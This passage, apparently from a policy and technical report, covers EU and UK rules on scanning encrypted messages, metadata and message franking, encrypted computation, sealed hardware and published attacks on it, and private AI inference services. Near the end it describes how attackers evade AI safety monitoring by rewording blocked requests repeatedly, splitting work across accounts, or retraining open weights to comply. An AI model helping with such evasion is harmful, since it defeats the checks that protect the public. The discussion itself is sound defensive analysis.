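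That ambiguity became more important in late November. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that, according to a leaked document, Ireland, which now holds the Council presidency, has proposed removing the explicit protection for end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Companies would not have to use it, but users would have little say if their provider adopted it.

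According to anoni.net's summary of the German diplomatic cable of 18 November, France had already presented giving up on scanning encrypted messages as a concession by the member states. If governments see it that way, they may want something in return. But Parliament has treated protection for encrypted messages as a condition for discussing detection at all.

Most of the open dispute concerns messages that providers can read. At least nine governments want to let providers search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants searches only for known images, among specific users and with a judge's approval. Meister reports that the Council's own legal service objects to general searches of private communications, even voluntary ones. Member states doubt that targeted orders would add much, because police already have other ways to investigate suspects.

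Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the sixth round of political talks ended in late September without a deal on private chats. Nearly 600 scientists then urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

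The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December with a new negotiating mandate on the agenda. Reuter's report that afternoon did not give the outcome and described an agreement at the next talks, on 8 December, as far from certain. If those talks fail, the temporary regulation, which excludes encrypted messages, remains in force until April 2028.

### The British power

British law has no such exclusion. Section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child sexual abuse content, in private messages as well as public posts. Ofcom can also order a company to make its best efforts to develop suitable technology. The Act does not mention client-side scanning, but an end-to-end encrypted app would have few other ways to comply with an order to find images in private messages.

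Before issuing an order, Ofcom must obtain an expert's report on the service and consider the effects on privacy and whether a less intrusive measure would work. Signal's president said in 2023 that the company would leave Britain if the law forced it to weaken its encryption. That September, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum accuracy standards. Supporters of encryption welcomed this as a retreat, but the power stayed in the Act.

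Ofcom cannot use the power until ministers have approved the accuracy standards and a product has passed them. Neither had happened when Ofcom's consultation on those standards closed in March 2025. A standard based on the share of flags that are correct in a test set full of abuse images could approve a classifier whose flags would nearly all be wrong in ordinary private messages.

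## Detecting harm without reading the messages

A provider that cannot read its users' messages can still find some of the harmful ones. It can watch how accounts behave and act on messages that recipients report. Cryptographers and chip makers offer two other methods, in which a program checks messages that the provider's staff never see. The program either works on encrypted data or runs inside sealed hardware.

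### What accounts and traffic give away

If an outside sender mails forty hospital employees within two minutes, and each message carries an encrypted block of almost exactly the same size, that pattern is good reason for the hospital's gateway to hold the messages, even though it can't decrypt them. A messaging company usually has more evidence, including the age of an account, how many people it contacts in an hour and how often other users have reported it.

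These signals are weak individually, but a provider can combine them by multiplying odds:

odds(harmful | signals) = odds(harmful) × L₁ × L₂ × …

Each L is the share of harmful accounts that show a signal, divided by the share of harmless accounts that show it. In an invented example, one account in 1,000 sends spam, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. Half of the spam accounts are less than a day old, compared with 5% of the others, so L₁ is 10. 40% of the spam accounts message more than 100 people in an hour, compared with 0.2% of the others, so L₂ is 200. An account that shows both signals has odds of 2,000 to 999, or about a 67% chance of being a spammer. This assumes the signals are independent. If harmless new users tend to message everyone they know, the true figure is lower.

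The method is suited to detecting abuse that requires many messages. A man grooming one child may write no more often than the child's friends do, and malware sent from Anna's infected laptop to one regular contact looks like her ordinary mail.

Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed 13 people from 11 companies and organisations between April and June 2021 about how providers use such signals, and reported the results in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*. Their services ranged from a hobby site with about 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp, with two billion. Nine of the 13 used metadata, which is information about a message or user other than the message's content. All nine looked at account names, internet addresses and activity rates. Eight looked at the account's age and earlier reports against it, and five looked at the user's network of contacts.

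All nine providers used metadata against spam and fake accounts, and eight used it against child sexual abuse imagery. The second figure is surprising, since a message count can't reveal that an image shows abuse. Part of the explanation may be that Pfefferkorn counted profile pictures as metadata, and seven providers used them. A provider can compare profile pictures with a list of known abuse images even if it encrypts every message.

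Metadata analysis takes little computing time, but the provider has to collect and keep records of who talks to whom. An employer could use the same records to identify strike organisers. Several of Pfefferkorn's respondents used metadata only to decide which accounts a human moderator should review. With end-to-end encryption, the moderator cannot read the messages unless someone in the conversation shares them.

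### How a recipient can prove what someone sent

Ben can always show a provider what Anna wrote to him, but it is hard to prove that he didn't make it up. Screenshots are easy to fake, and the encryption doesn't help because Ben holds the message key and could use it to encrypt a different message. A signature from Anna would prove that she wrote the message, but it would prove this to anyone who saw it, and many people don't want that for a private chat.

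Message franking gives the proof to the provider alone. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) sets out the version built for an optional encrypted mode in its Messenger app. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly find a second key and text that produce the same code. If Anna sends Ben a message, the scheme works like this:

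1. Anna's app picks a random 256-bit number N and puts it inside the message, giving M. It then computes the franking tag T = HMAC(N, M).
2. The app encrypts M for Ben, sends the ciphertext and T to Facebook, and deletes its other copies of N.
3. Facebook computes a second tag, R = HMAC(k, T ‖ context). Here k is a key that only Facebook holds, the context includes the sender, the recipient and the time, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Facebook passes the ciphertext, T and R to Ben.
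4. Ben's app decrypts M, finds N inside it and recomputes T. If the result differs from the tag it received, the app discards the message without displaying it.
5. If Ben reports the message, his app sends M, N, R and the context to Facebook.
6. Facebook recomputes T from M and N, then recomputes R with its own key. If R matches, Anna's account really did send Ben that message at that time.

Cryptographers call T a commitment. It fixes the message without revealing it, like a sealed envelope that Anna leaves with Facebook. If T were an ordinary fingerprint of the message, Facebook could compute the fingerprint of "yes", or of a known abuse image, and compare it with T. But T also depends on the random number N, and Facebook can't test any guess without it. Every message has its own N, so reporting one message doesn't reveal the rest of the conversation.

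Without the check in step 4, Anna could attach a meaningless tag to an abusive message, and Ben's report of it would fail. Ben's app must finish checking before it shows him anything, as mail programs repaired after EFAIL must.

Only Facebook can verify R, and Facebook could also produce a valid R for any text. Ben therefore can't use the tag to convince a newspaper, and a court would have to trust Facebook. The designers wanted this because it lets Anna deny the message to everyone except the company.

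The scheme had a flaw because Facebook encrypted attachments with AES-GCM, the method that S/MIME adopted after EFAIL. AES-GCM does not stop a dishonest sender from preparing one ciphertext that decrypts to different things under different keys. The abstract of a talk called *Message Franking* describes how a sender could have used this to send abusive material that the recipient could not report. The researchers told Facebook about the flaw, received a bounty, and designed encryption that commits the sender to a single message.

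Reports also tend to contain several messages, since "do it tonight" means little without the message before it. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) notes that earlier schemes handled only one message at a time, and proposes a protocol that also lets a moderator verify how the reported messages follow from one another. The person reporting could still leave out an awkward part of the exchange.

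Franking adds very little computation. The larger expense is the staff who read the reports, many of which they can't act on. Pfefferkorn cites a Twitter trial in three countries in which only about 10% of misinformation reports were actionable. The provider must also know who sent each message, so the franking schemes now in use don't work in systems that hide the sender from the provider.

The main limitation is that somebody in the conversation has to object. Two people who willingly exchange abuse images won't report each other. A child may not recognise grooming, or may be too frightened to report it. In a 2021 survey by the charity Thorn, most minors were confident that they could use reporting tools, but fewer than half had used them after a potentially harmful encounter. If Ben reports an infected contract, he has probably already opened it, although his report could still protect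 his colleagues.

### What providers said worked best

Pfefferkorn asked her 13 respondents which method their service found most useful against each of 12 kinds of abuse. The table leaves out those who didn't know or didn't answer.

| Type of abuse | Automated content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Grooming and other child sexual exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
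| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots and fake accounts | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Harassment and threats | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Copyright and similar infringement | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Adult pornography | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Scanning is clearly more useful than other detection methods only for child sexual abuse imagery. Pfefferkorn concluded that encryption would hinder detection most there and much less elsewhere. This helps answer officials who argue that a provider without access to content can do nothing. It also explains why the scanning debate keeps returning to this crime, which recipients rarely report and for which a list of known images already exists.

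User reports lead scanning by five votes to four in the malware row, but that lead is less reassuring for the hospital than it looks, because some of the votes came from services that did no scanning and so had little to compare. Among the nine services that did scan, four found scanning most useful against phishing and malware, two preferred user reports and one preferred metadata. Scanning also led slightly for grooming in that group, with three votes to two for metadata and one for user reports.

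With 13 respondents, one changed answer could reverse the result in several rows. The question did not define "most useful", and as Pfefferkorn acknowledges, large American companies dominate the sample. The answers date from 2021, before language models that can follow a conversation were in wide use. Classifiers for harassment or grooming have probably improved a good deal since then, so scanning might well get more votes if the survey were repeated. In that case, encryption would hinder providers' detection of abuse more than these figures suggest.

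### Computing on encrypted messages

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on ciphertext without decrypting it. Given the encrypted forms of two numbers, anyone can produce the encrypted form of their sum without learning either number. A simple spam filter needs little more than that. It gives each word a weight w and adds up the weights of the words in a message:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

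Here x₁ is the number of times the first word appears, and so on. Ben's program encrypts the counts and sends them to a server that knows the weights. The server multiplies each encrypted count by its weight and adds the results without decrypting anything. It sends the encrypted score to Ben's program, which decrypts it and compares it with a threshold.

Ben now knows whether the message is probably spam, and the company that runs the filter has never seen the message or kept a readable copy of the score. This works well for protecting Ben, but it doesn't help the provider detect abuse, because only Ben can decrypt the score.

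The provider can't keep a copy of the key, because in an ordinary homomorphic scheme the key that decrypts the score also decrypts the word counts. Ben's program could decrypt the score and send it to the provider, but then the provider is relying on software controlled by the person it wants to check. Forcing that software to report honestly would be client-side scanning, even though a server computes the score.

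Secure multi-party computation is a way round this. Several organisations each hold a fragment of the data that is meaningless on its own, and they compute on the fragments together. For example, to share the number 7 between two companies, Ben's program can give one of them 62 and the other 45. These add up to 107, and keeping only the last two digits, by agreement, gives 7. To multiply the secret by a weight of 3, each company triples its own fragment, giving 186 and 135. These add up to 321, whose last two digits are 21, the correct answer, and neither company has learned that the secret was 7.

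At the end, the companies can send their fragments of the verdict to the recipients specified in the protocol. The provider could therefore receive a single bit about Ben's message without being able to read the rest. Ben has to trust that the companies won't pool their fragments, which would reveal everything. He might reasonably trust a mail provider and a civil liberties group not to do this, but be less sure about two firms in the same country that could receive the same court order.

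With both techniques, the sender's or recipient's program has to prepare a second version of the message for inspection, because a classifier can't compute on S/MIME ciphertext. A dishonest sender could give Ben one text and the classifier another. Preventing this takes a further cryptographic proof that the two versions match, which requires more computation.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation and communication these techniques require. Both handle addition easily, but a language model also needs huge numbers of multiplications and other operations that are harder for them. Homomorphic ciphertexts contain a little random noise that grows with each operation, and the server has to run a slow procedure to reduce it before it corrupts the answer. Multi-party computation avoids the noise, but the parties have to exchange data at almost every step. In *AI Assistants*, de Alfaro,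 Fábrega and colleagues say these methods offer the same level of confidentiality as end-to-end encryption but are far from practical for large AI models.

In published tests, language models run far more slowly when the text stays hidden from the servers processing it. THOR, a homomorphic system described in 2024, took ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT-base, a small language model often used for classification, on 128 tokens (words or parts of words). Without encryption, a graphics processor does this in a few thousandths of a second. PUMA, a multi-party system for three servers described in 2023, took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B, a model that ordinarily produces dozens of tokens per second.

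A verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" needs only one token. But at five minutes per message, one such system would take nine and a half years to check a million messages, and a company that wanted to check a million a day would need almost 3,500 systems. Newer systems are faster, but even a hundredfold improvement on these figures would leave encrypted inference at least a hundred times slower than ordinary inference.

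Smaller tasks are practical. Apple's abandoned plan for iCloud Photos would have used related cryptography on ordinary phones to compare a photo's fingerprint with a secret list. For now, cryptography alone can hide the matching of known items with a reasonable amount of computation, but hiding a language model's classification takes far more.

### Sealing the classifier in hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor, designed to keep the machine's owner from reading its contents. The processor encrypts the memory used by the program running there, and even the server's operating system doesn't have the key. The program itself works on plaintext at nearly full speed, which makes it practical to run a large language model this way.

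Before sending anything, Anna's program needs to know that it is dealing with such a machine. It learns this through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware saying which program runs in the sealed part. In the usual terms, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, an "attester" supplies claims about itself and a "relying party" decides whether to trust it. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. Anna's program sends the server a random number n, so that the server can't reuse an old answer.
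2. When the sealed program started, the processor computed a fingerprint h of its code. The sealed program now creates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one inside.
3. The processor signs a report containing h, the new public key and n. It uses a signing key that the chip's manufacturer has vouched for.
4. Anna's program checks the signature and n. It also compares h with the fingerprint of a program that Anna, or someone she trusts, has examined.
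5. If everything matches, Anna's program encrypts the message's session key K with the public key from the report: w₄ = Enc(pk of sealed program, K).

That last line is the formula for giving a scanner a key, and a sealed classifier is an additional reader. But this reader is meant to be a known program that cannot pass on what it has read. Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless, so somebody still has to study the code and confirm that its only output is the verdict.

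The fingerprint also typically covers only the software loaded at the start. If the sealed program later downloads a list of forbidden items, the provider can replace the list without changing h. To prevent this, the designers would have to build the list into the measured program or have the program accept only lists that outside organisations have signed.

The hospital might want something between a verdict on every message and no verdict at all. A sealed program could count infected attachments across the whole staff and alert the IT department only when the count reached 40. The department would learn about the outbreak without learning who had received the infected attachments. This still needs care, because if the department could send 39 infected messages of its own and then let Ben's through, it could tell from the alarm whether Ben's message was infected.

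Speed is the strongest argument for sealed hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Protection made them about 1–3% slower with a good configuration, but could make them 30–40% slower with standard software as shipped. The calculations themselves took no longer. The delay came from encrypting the traffic between chips and the commands to the graphics processor. Each command took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, so software that sent hundreds of small commands slowed down the most.

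A safety classifier may slow down by more than 1–3%, however. Asad and Grunseid found the smallest slowdowns when a model wrote long answers, and they list short answers to long inputs among the cases with larger slowdowns. A classifier fits that description because it reads a whole message and answers in one word. The extra delay came mainly from encrypted traffic between several graphics processors, so a classifier small enough to run on one processor should largely avoid it. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. They measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

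### Attacks on the seal

Attacks have weakened that security over the past two years. In September 2025, researchers announced Battering RAM, an attack on Intel and AMD servers that requires physical access to the motherboard. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university behind it, suggested that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could have such access, and that the attack would leave no trace.

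Battering RAM worked only on an older type of memory, but a month later Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attacked the current type. Their equipment cost under $1,000 with second-hand parts, whereas earlier estimates for such attacks were around $170,000. They extracted an Intel machine's attestation key and could then sign any report they liked. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, brought the cost of parts down to $159. Their device takes minutes to install, after which an attacker can work entirely through software.

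A forged attestation is more serious than a leak from one server. Anna's program would check the signature, find the expected fingerprint and release the session key to an unprotected machine. Chuang and colleagues showed that the attack can extend to graphics processors, by passing off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own while running the work without protection.

Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security specialist Schneier (2025) objected that these products should withstand physical access. Customers could reasonably expect that, since the main selling point is protection from the company that owns the server, and that company has physical access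 to it. The manufacturers' position is still workable for a hospital that trusts its cloud company's premises and mainly fears hackers.

Other attacks need no physical access. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) showed that the operator of an Intel server could, without breaking the encryption, reconstruct text that users sent to a sealed language model. A language model first converts text into numbered tokens by looking up each piece in a table, and the operator can observe which parts of memory the program accesses during the lookup. A sealed classifier based on a language model would convert every message it inspected in the same way. Hornetz and colleagues also built a lookup method that hides the access pattern, with a slowdown they considered acceptable. Intel does not claim to protect against this kind of leak, so the developers of the sealed program would have to add the defence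 themselves.

Researchers also disclosed two attacks on AMD's equivalent this autumn. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack that lets a server's operator read and change protected memory or obtain a false attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), reading and writing the memory succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, though the team tested only one processor and needed control of its start-up firmware. Skyfall, which another team disclosed the same week, let an operator recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD has issued fixes for its own chips' code, but server makers were not due to receive the remaining firmware for Mior until December.

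Even when the hardware is genuine and its attestation is accurate, the message may go to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. None prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine server's attestation while the user's program encrypted its data to a different machine. The flaw affected real products, including the system behind WhatsApp's AI features. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) observes that the genuine service can keep working as expected during the attack, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

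*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the server also prove that it belongs to a trustworthy organisation whose premises rule out physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators are adopting similar checks on a machine's location. These checks would stop a criminal from running a fake server in a garage. But they require users to trust the operator again, which sealed hardware was supposed to make unnecessary. If Anna is worried about the provider itself, proof that the machine is in the provider's building won't help her.

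Sealed hardware is still useful despite these attacks. Any administrator of an ordinary scanner can read every message, whereas an attacker on a sealed one needs a flaw, some skill and often physical access to the server. De Alfaro and colleagues call sealed hardware a significant improvement over processing plaintext, but say it can't replace end-to-end encryption because its security depends on entirely different things. Users would have to trust physical components such as the wiring of a memory chip, and trusting the mathematics of a cipher gives them no particular reason to do so.

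### The rule and the verdict

If the hardware makers fix every flaw, sealing will hide Anna's message from the provider's staff, but somebody will still have to choose the rule and decide who receives the verdict.

De Alfaro and colleagues propose a strict rule that AI features in encrypted apps should use a user's encrypted content only to serve that user's own requests. The rule would allow a malware warning that Ben has asked for. But they would consider an abuse detector that sends its verdict to the provider a breach of end-to-end encryption, even if secure hardware kept the text from ever leaking.

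A provider could make the arrangement more acceptable by publishing the rule, letting outside bodies approve changes and showing users every verdict about them. Attestation can support some of this, since a user's program can refuse any classifier whose fingerprint isn't on a public list. For child abuse material, though, the provider can't publish the images the rule is based on, and it won't want to tell suspects that it has flagged them.

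## AI services that cannot read their users' conversations

A mail provider carries messages between other people, but an AI company is usually one of the two parties to a chat. If Anna asks an ordinary chatbot to check her contract, the recipient is a language model on the company's servers. TLS protects the text in transit, but the company then has the plaintext because the model needs it to answer. The company can monitor the conversation without an extra key, so the conflict between scanning and encryption doesn't arise.

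*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) describes how providers typically use their access to conversations. Classifiers check prompts and answers, human reviewers look at some conversations, and the provider refers the most serious ones to the police. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all store chat histories by default, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but they can stay on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days for safety monitoring.

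The conflict appears when a provider gives up some or all of this access. Providers do this in four kinds of service, and the table shows what each should expose if it works as designed.

| Service | Who can see the plaintext | Checks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI feature inside an encrypted messenger | The people in the conversation, plus the AI provider if the model runs on ordinary servers | Depends on where the model runs |
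| Private chat on sealed hardware | The user and the sealed program | Refusals, classifiers inside the sealed program, reports from the user |
| Business service with zero data retention or customer-held keys | The customer, and the provider's systems while they process it | Automated checks on each request and, in newer schemes, across requests |
| Model on the user's own machine | The user | Whatever the developer trained into the model |

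### An assistant in a conversation between other people

Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe have a group chat in an encrypted app, and Ben asks an AI feature to summarise 200 messages he has missed. His phone has already decrypted them, so it can pass the text to whichever model the feature uses, and Anna cannot tell whether it has.

In Apple Intelligence, launched in late 2024, who can read a user's messages depends on where the model runs. The phone handles simple requests with a small model on the device, so nobody new can read the messages. It sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers designed so that even Apple cannot read the data. If the user allows it, the phone can also send requests to ChatGPT, which receives the text in readable form. If the user has logged in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI may keep that text and train on it unless the user has changed their settings.

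*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) proposed rules on training, processing, disclosure and consent for features of this kind. Mallory Knodel had also led the expired IETF draft that tried to define end-to-end encryption, and the new rules are similarly strict.

"How to Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI" concludes that no company can train a shared model on end-to-end encrypted messages without breaking the confidentiality that the encryption promises. A model's answers depend on its training data, so anyone who uses the model learns something derived from other people's messages. Models also sometimes repeat passages of their training text almost word for word.

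Developers can limit this with differential privacy, which adds randomness to training so that no single message affects the result very much. If D and D′ are two sets of messages that differ in one message, training is differentially private when, for every set S of possible models:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

A smaller ε means less leakage. To match encryption, ε would have to be 0, which would make the two probabilities equal. Training on the messages would then be pointless, because the model would come out the same whatever they said. A model that only Ben can use, trained only on his own messages, could be acceptable if the company isolated it properly. It would cost less to use a general model that looks up Ben's messages when he asks a question and keeps nothing afterwards.

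Knodel and colleagues say AI processing should happen on the user's device whenever possible. If it happens elsewhere, no third party should be able to see or use the messages, or anything derived from them, without breaking the encryption, and the company should use a user's messages only to fulfil that user's requests. Of the techniques they consider, only homomorphic encryption could meet these conditions on a server, and they cite an estimate that running an average-sized language model that way would cost about $5,000 per word.

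Under the disclosure rule, a messaging company should not claim end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses message content by default. A caveat in a footnote or the terms of service is not enough. A company that ignores this rule could face legal trouble in the United States. Zoom, for example, settled with the Federal Trade Commission after advertising end-to-end encryption that did not protect all its calls.

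AI features should generally be off until the user turns them on, and agreeing to use the app should not count as agreeing to them. Users should be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, although withdrawing can't remove their messages from a model already trained on them. Consent is harder in group chats. Ben can agree to an AI summary that includes Anna's messages, but consent law does little for someone in her position.

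### The verdict on sealed hardware, and Green's reply

Like de Alfaro and colleagues, Knodel and colleagues accept that sealed hardware is a large improvement on ordinary servers but no substitute for encryption. They say a system that relies on such hardware for confidentiality "cannot accurately be described as offering E2EE" (end-to-end encryption).

*How to Think about End-to-End Encryption and AI* applies its four rules to Apple's three ways of processing a request. The model on the phone passes all of them. Private Cloud Compute satisfies the rules on training and consent, but Apple should tell users prominently that it does not give end-to-end security. Apple should also tell people who have turned Apple Intelligence off, since their friends' phones may send their messages to Private Cloud Compute. The ChatGPT option fails the processing rule because OpenAI can use the content, and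 it fails the training rule for users whose account settings allow training.

The rules are stricter than encrypted apps have been in practice. Knodel and colleagues found no major app that keeps all content from outsiders. Signal, for example, can show a preview of a linked web page, which reveals the link to someone else. They accept such features when these are "strictly limited" and users can switch them off, though they admit that "strictly limited" is ambiguous. A summary of 200 messages plainly exceeds that limit, but something like a warning about one suspicious link would be harder to judge.

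Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the paper but said he didn't agree with all its conclusions. He didn't list the ones he rejected, but his account of encryption differs from the paper's in one important way. He holds that end-to-end encryption delivers a message safely to the participants' devices and does not govern what the devices do next. On this view, the encryption hasn't failed if Ben's phone uploads Anna's messages to a server. The upload may still break a broader promise, such as a company's assurance that it can't read its users' messages.

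Green's distinction between a technical guarantee and a promise to users is useful because it explains how a company can use strong encryption and still mislead people. But Knodel and colleagues have the better rule for labels, because Anna is relying on what the app told her and would hardly be reassured to learn that her message was secure until it arrived. The disagreement is fairly small in practice, since Green also considers Apple's sealed servers much weaker than encryption and much better than ordinary AI servers, and he wants companies to tell users what happens to their messages.

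Green is more worried about who will be allowed to question the assistant. A capable assistant with access to everything on a user's phone could tell the police whether the user seems to be cheating on their taxes, whether it runs on a sealed server or on the phone itself. The rule that a user's content may serve only that user's requests would forbid this, but a government could override it by law. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) find AI that runs entirely on the device less concerning than AI on a company's server, but Green's worry applies to both.

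### Private chats with a company's own model

On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a private mode for its assistant in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Until then, questions to Meta AI in WhatsApp reached Meta's servers in readable form, even though Meta couldn't read users' messages to friends. Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) that nobody, including Meta, can read the new chats, and that it does not save them.

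Incognito Chat uses Private Processing, the sealed system that WhatsApp first described in April 2025 for features such as message summaries. Christakis and Swire explain that the user's phone checks the server's attestation, then encrypts the question for the sealed program and sends it through a relay run by another company, Fastly. Fastly can see who sent the question but can't read it, and Meta's gateway receives the encrypted question without the user's identity. The sealed program erases the question and the answer after it replies.

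Outside reviews give some support to Meta's promise. The security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Private Processing, eight of them serious, and Meta fixed those eight before launch. Another company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the message-summary service and confirmed that the service kept no data. NCC Group also pointed out that users are anonymous only as long as Meta and the relay don't combine their data.

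The public logs meant to let outsiders check which software is running seem less reliable. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of these logs in May and found that 30 were still in their initial state and 10 had not been initialised. This casts doubt on whether anyone outside Meta could have verified that the company couldn't read chats, though it doesn't show that Meta could read any.

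Christakis and Swire call the result the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption for a service that needs a large model on a server. Whether that description is fair depends on whose words the model reads. Knodel and colleagues do not count a provider as a third party when a user asks its assistant a question directly. If Anna asks Meta AI about her own health, the seal gives her more privacy than an ordinary chatbot would, without reducing anyone else's. But Meta has also announced Side Chat, which will privately help a user with an existing WhatsApp conversation. If Ben uses it in his conversation with Anna, the model will read what she wrote to him, and she won't see its replies.

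This privacy makes the assistant less useful. Incognito Chat handles only text, and the server keeps nothing, so the model can't use information from earlier sessions. Meta also can't train on the chats, so it will have to improve the model with other data and with conversations that users choose to report.

Other companies are working on similar services, mostly for narrower uses. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for certain features on its Pixel phones. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, now offers sealed processing to businesses and plans to publish its model-serving software so auditors can check that it doesn't keep or leak data. OpenAI began testing a similar service, Private Inference, with a small group of business customers in late November, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Starts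 Testing Private Inference*. Anthropic has published a white paper on the technique.

Sealed hardware protects customers only if the operator uses it properly. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at a small provider that advertised sealed hardware but had left the affected server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, the hardware worked as intended, but intruders got in through flaws in the software. Volunteers had been reviewing that software for months and had noticed part of the weakness, but not the steps the intruders used.

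### Business customers who don't want their data kept

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records. It might choose a service with zero data retention, in which the provider promises to delete each prompt and answer after processing the request. The provider's computers still handle the plaintext, so zero retention does much less than sealed hardware to stop a dishonest administrator or an intruder from copying it during processing.

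Automated checks can still run on each request before the provider deletes it. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some serious misuse is visible only across several interactions. An attacker may test the safeguards repeatedly, divide the work among several accounts, or present each step as routine research.

An invented example shows how much evidence this can hide. Suppose that one customer account in about 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers make a certain kind of request three times as often as legitimate users do. One such request raises the odds that the account is hostile to only 3 in 100,000. If ten different requests each carry the same weight and are independent, the odds become:

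3¹⁰ / 100,000 = 59,049 / 100,000 ≈ 0.59

That is a probability of about 37%, which is high enough to investigate. A system can't get past the first figure if it keeps no record of earlier requests, or if it receives one request from each of ten accounts and can't link them. Real requests from one customer are rarely independent, so the true probability would be lower than 37%, but linking them would still help a great deal.

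Forgetting past requests also helps attackers who keep trying. Anthropic's help pages mention attackers who reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version succeeds. If each version independently has a 0.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. A check that examines each request separately would block almost all of them but could not detect the pattern.

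In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI responded to this problem in different ways. Anthropic told business customers that it would keep their data for 30 days if they used two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. Either the customer stores the data on its own systems, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. When the automated system finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity, while the customer receives the full alert.

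Anthropic announced its own scheme, EFS, in September. *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reported that customers keep the data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. Automated monitoring sends its findings directly to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything.

Sending alerts to the customer works well if, for example, a hospital's account has been stolen or an employee is misusing it, because the hospital knows its staff and can read the full record. It works badly if the customer is a front for a criminal group, since the criminals would receive the alert. OpenAI's design handles this case better because OpenAI also gets a signal and can close the account, but nobody there can read the conversation to check whether the signal was right. The customer can appeal by sharing the relevant content, so an innocent customer has to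 decide whether to give up the privacy of that content to clear its name.

Even when customers hold the keys, a program has to decrypt their records before the automated system can judge them, so customers must trust that program and whoever can change it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that neither zero retention nor Private Safety Processing applies to ordinary ChatGPT users. Even when a customer has zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material for a person to review, because US law requires providers to report apparent abuse material.

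### A model on the user's own machine

Some companies let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If the hospital runs such a model on its own servers, no outside provider handles its data, and the hospital decides what monitoring to install. A criminal can also run such a model, presumably without any monitoring.

The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can retrain it to comply, so developers also try to limit what the model learns. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released in November 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

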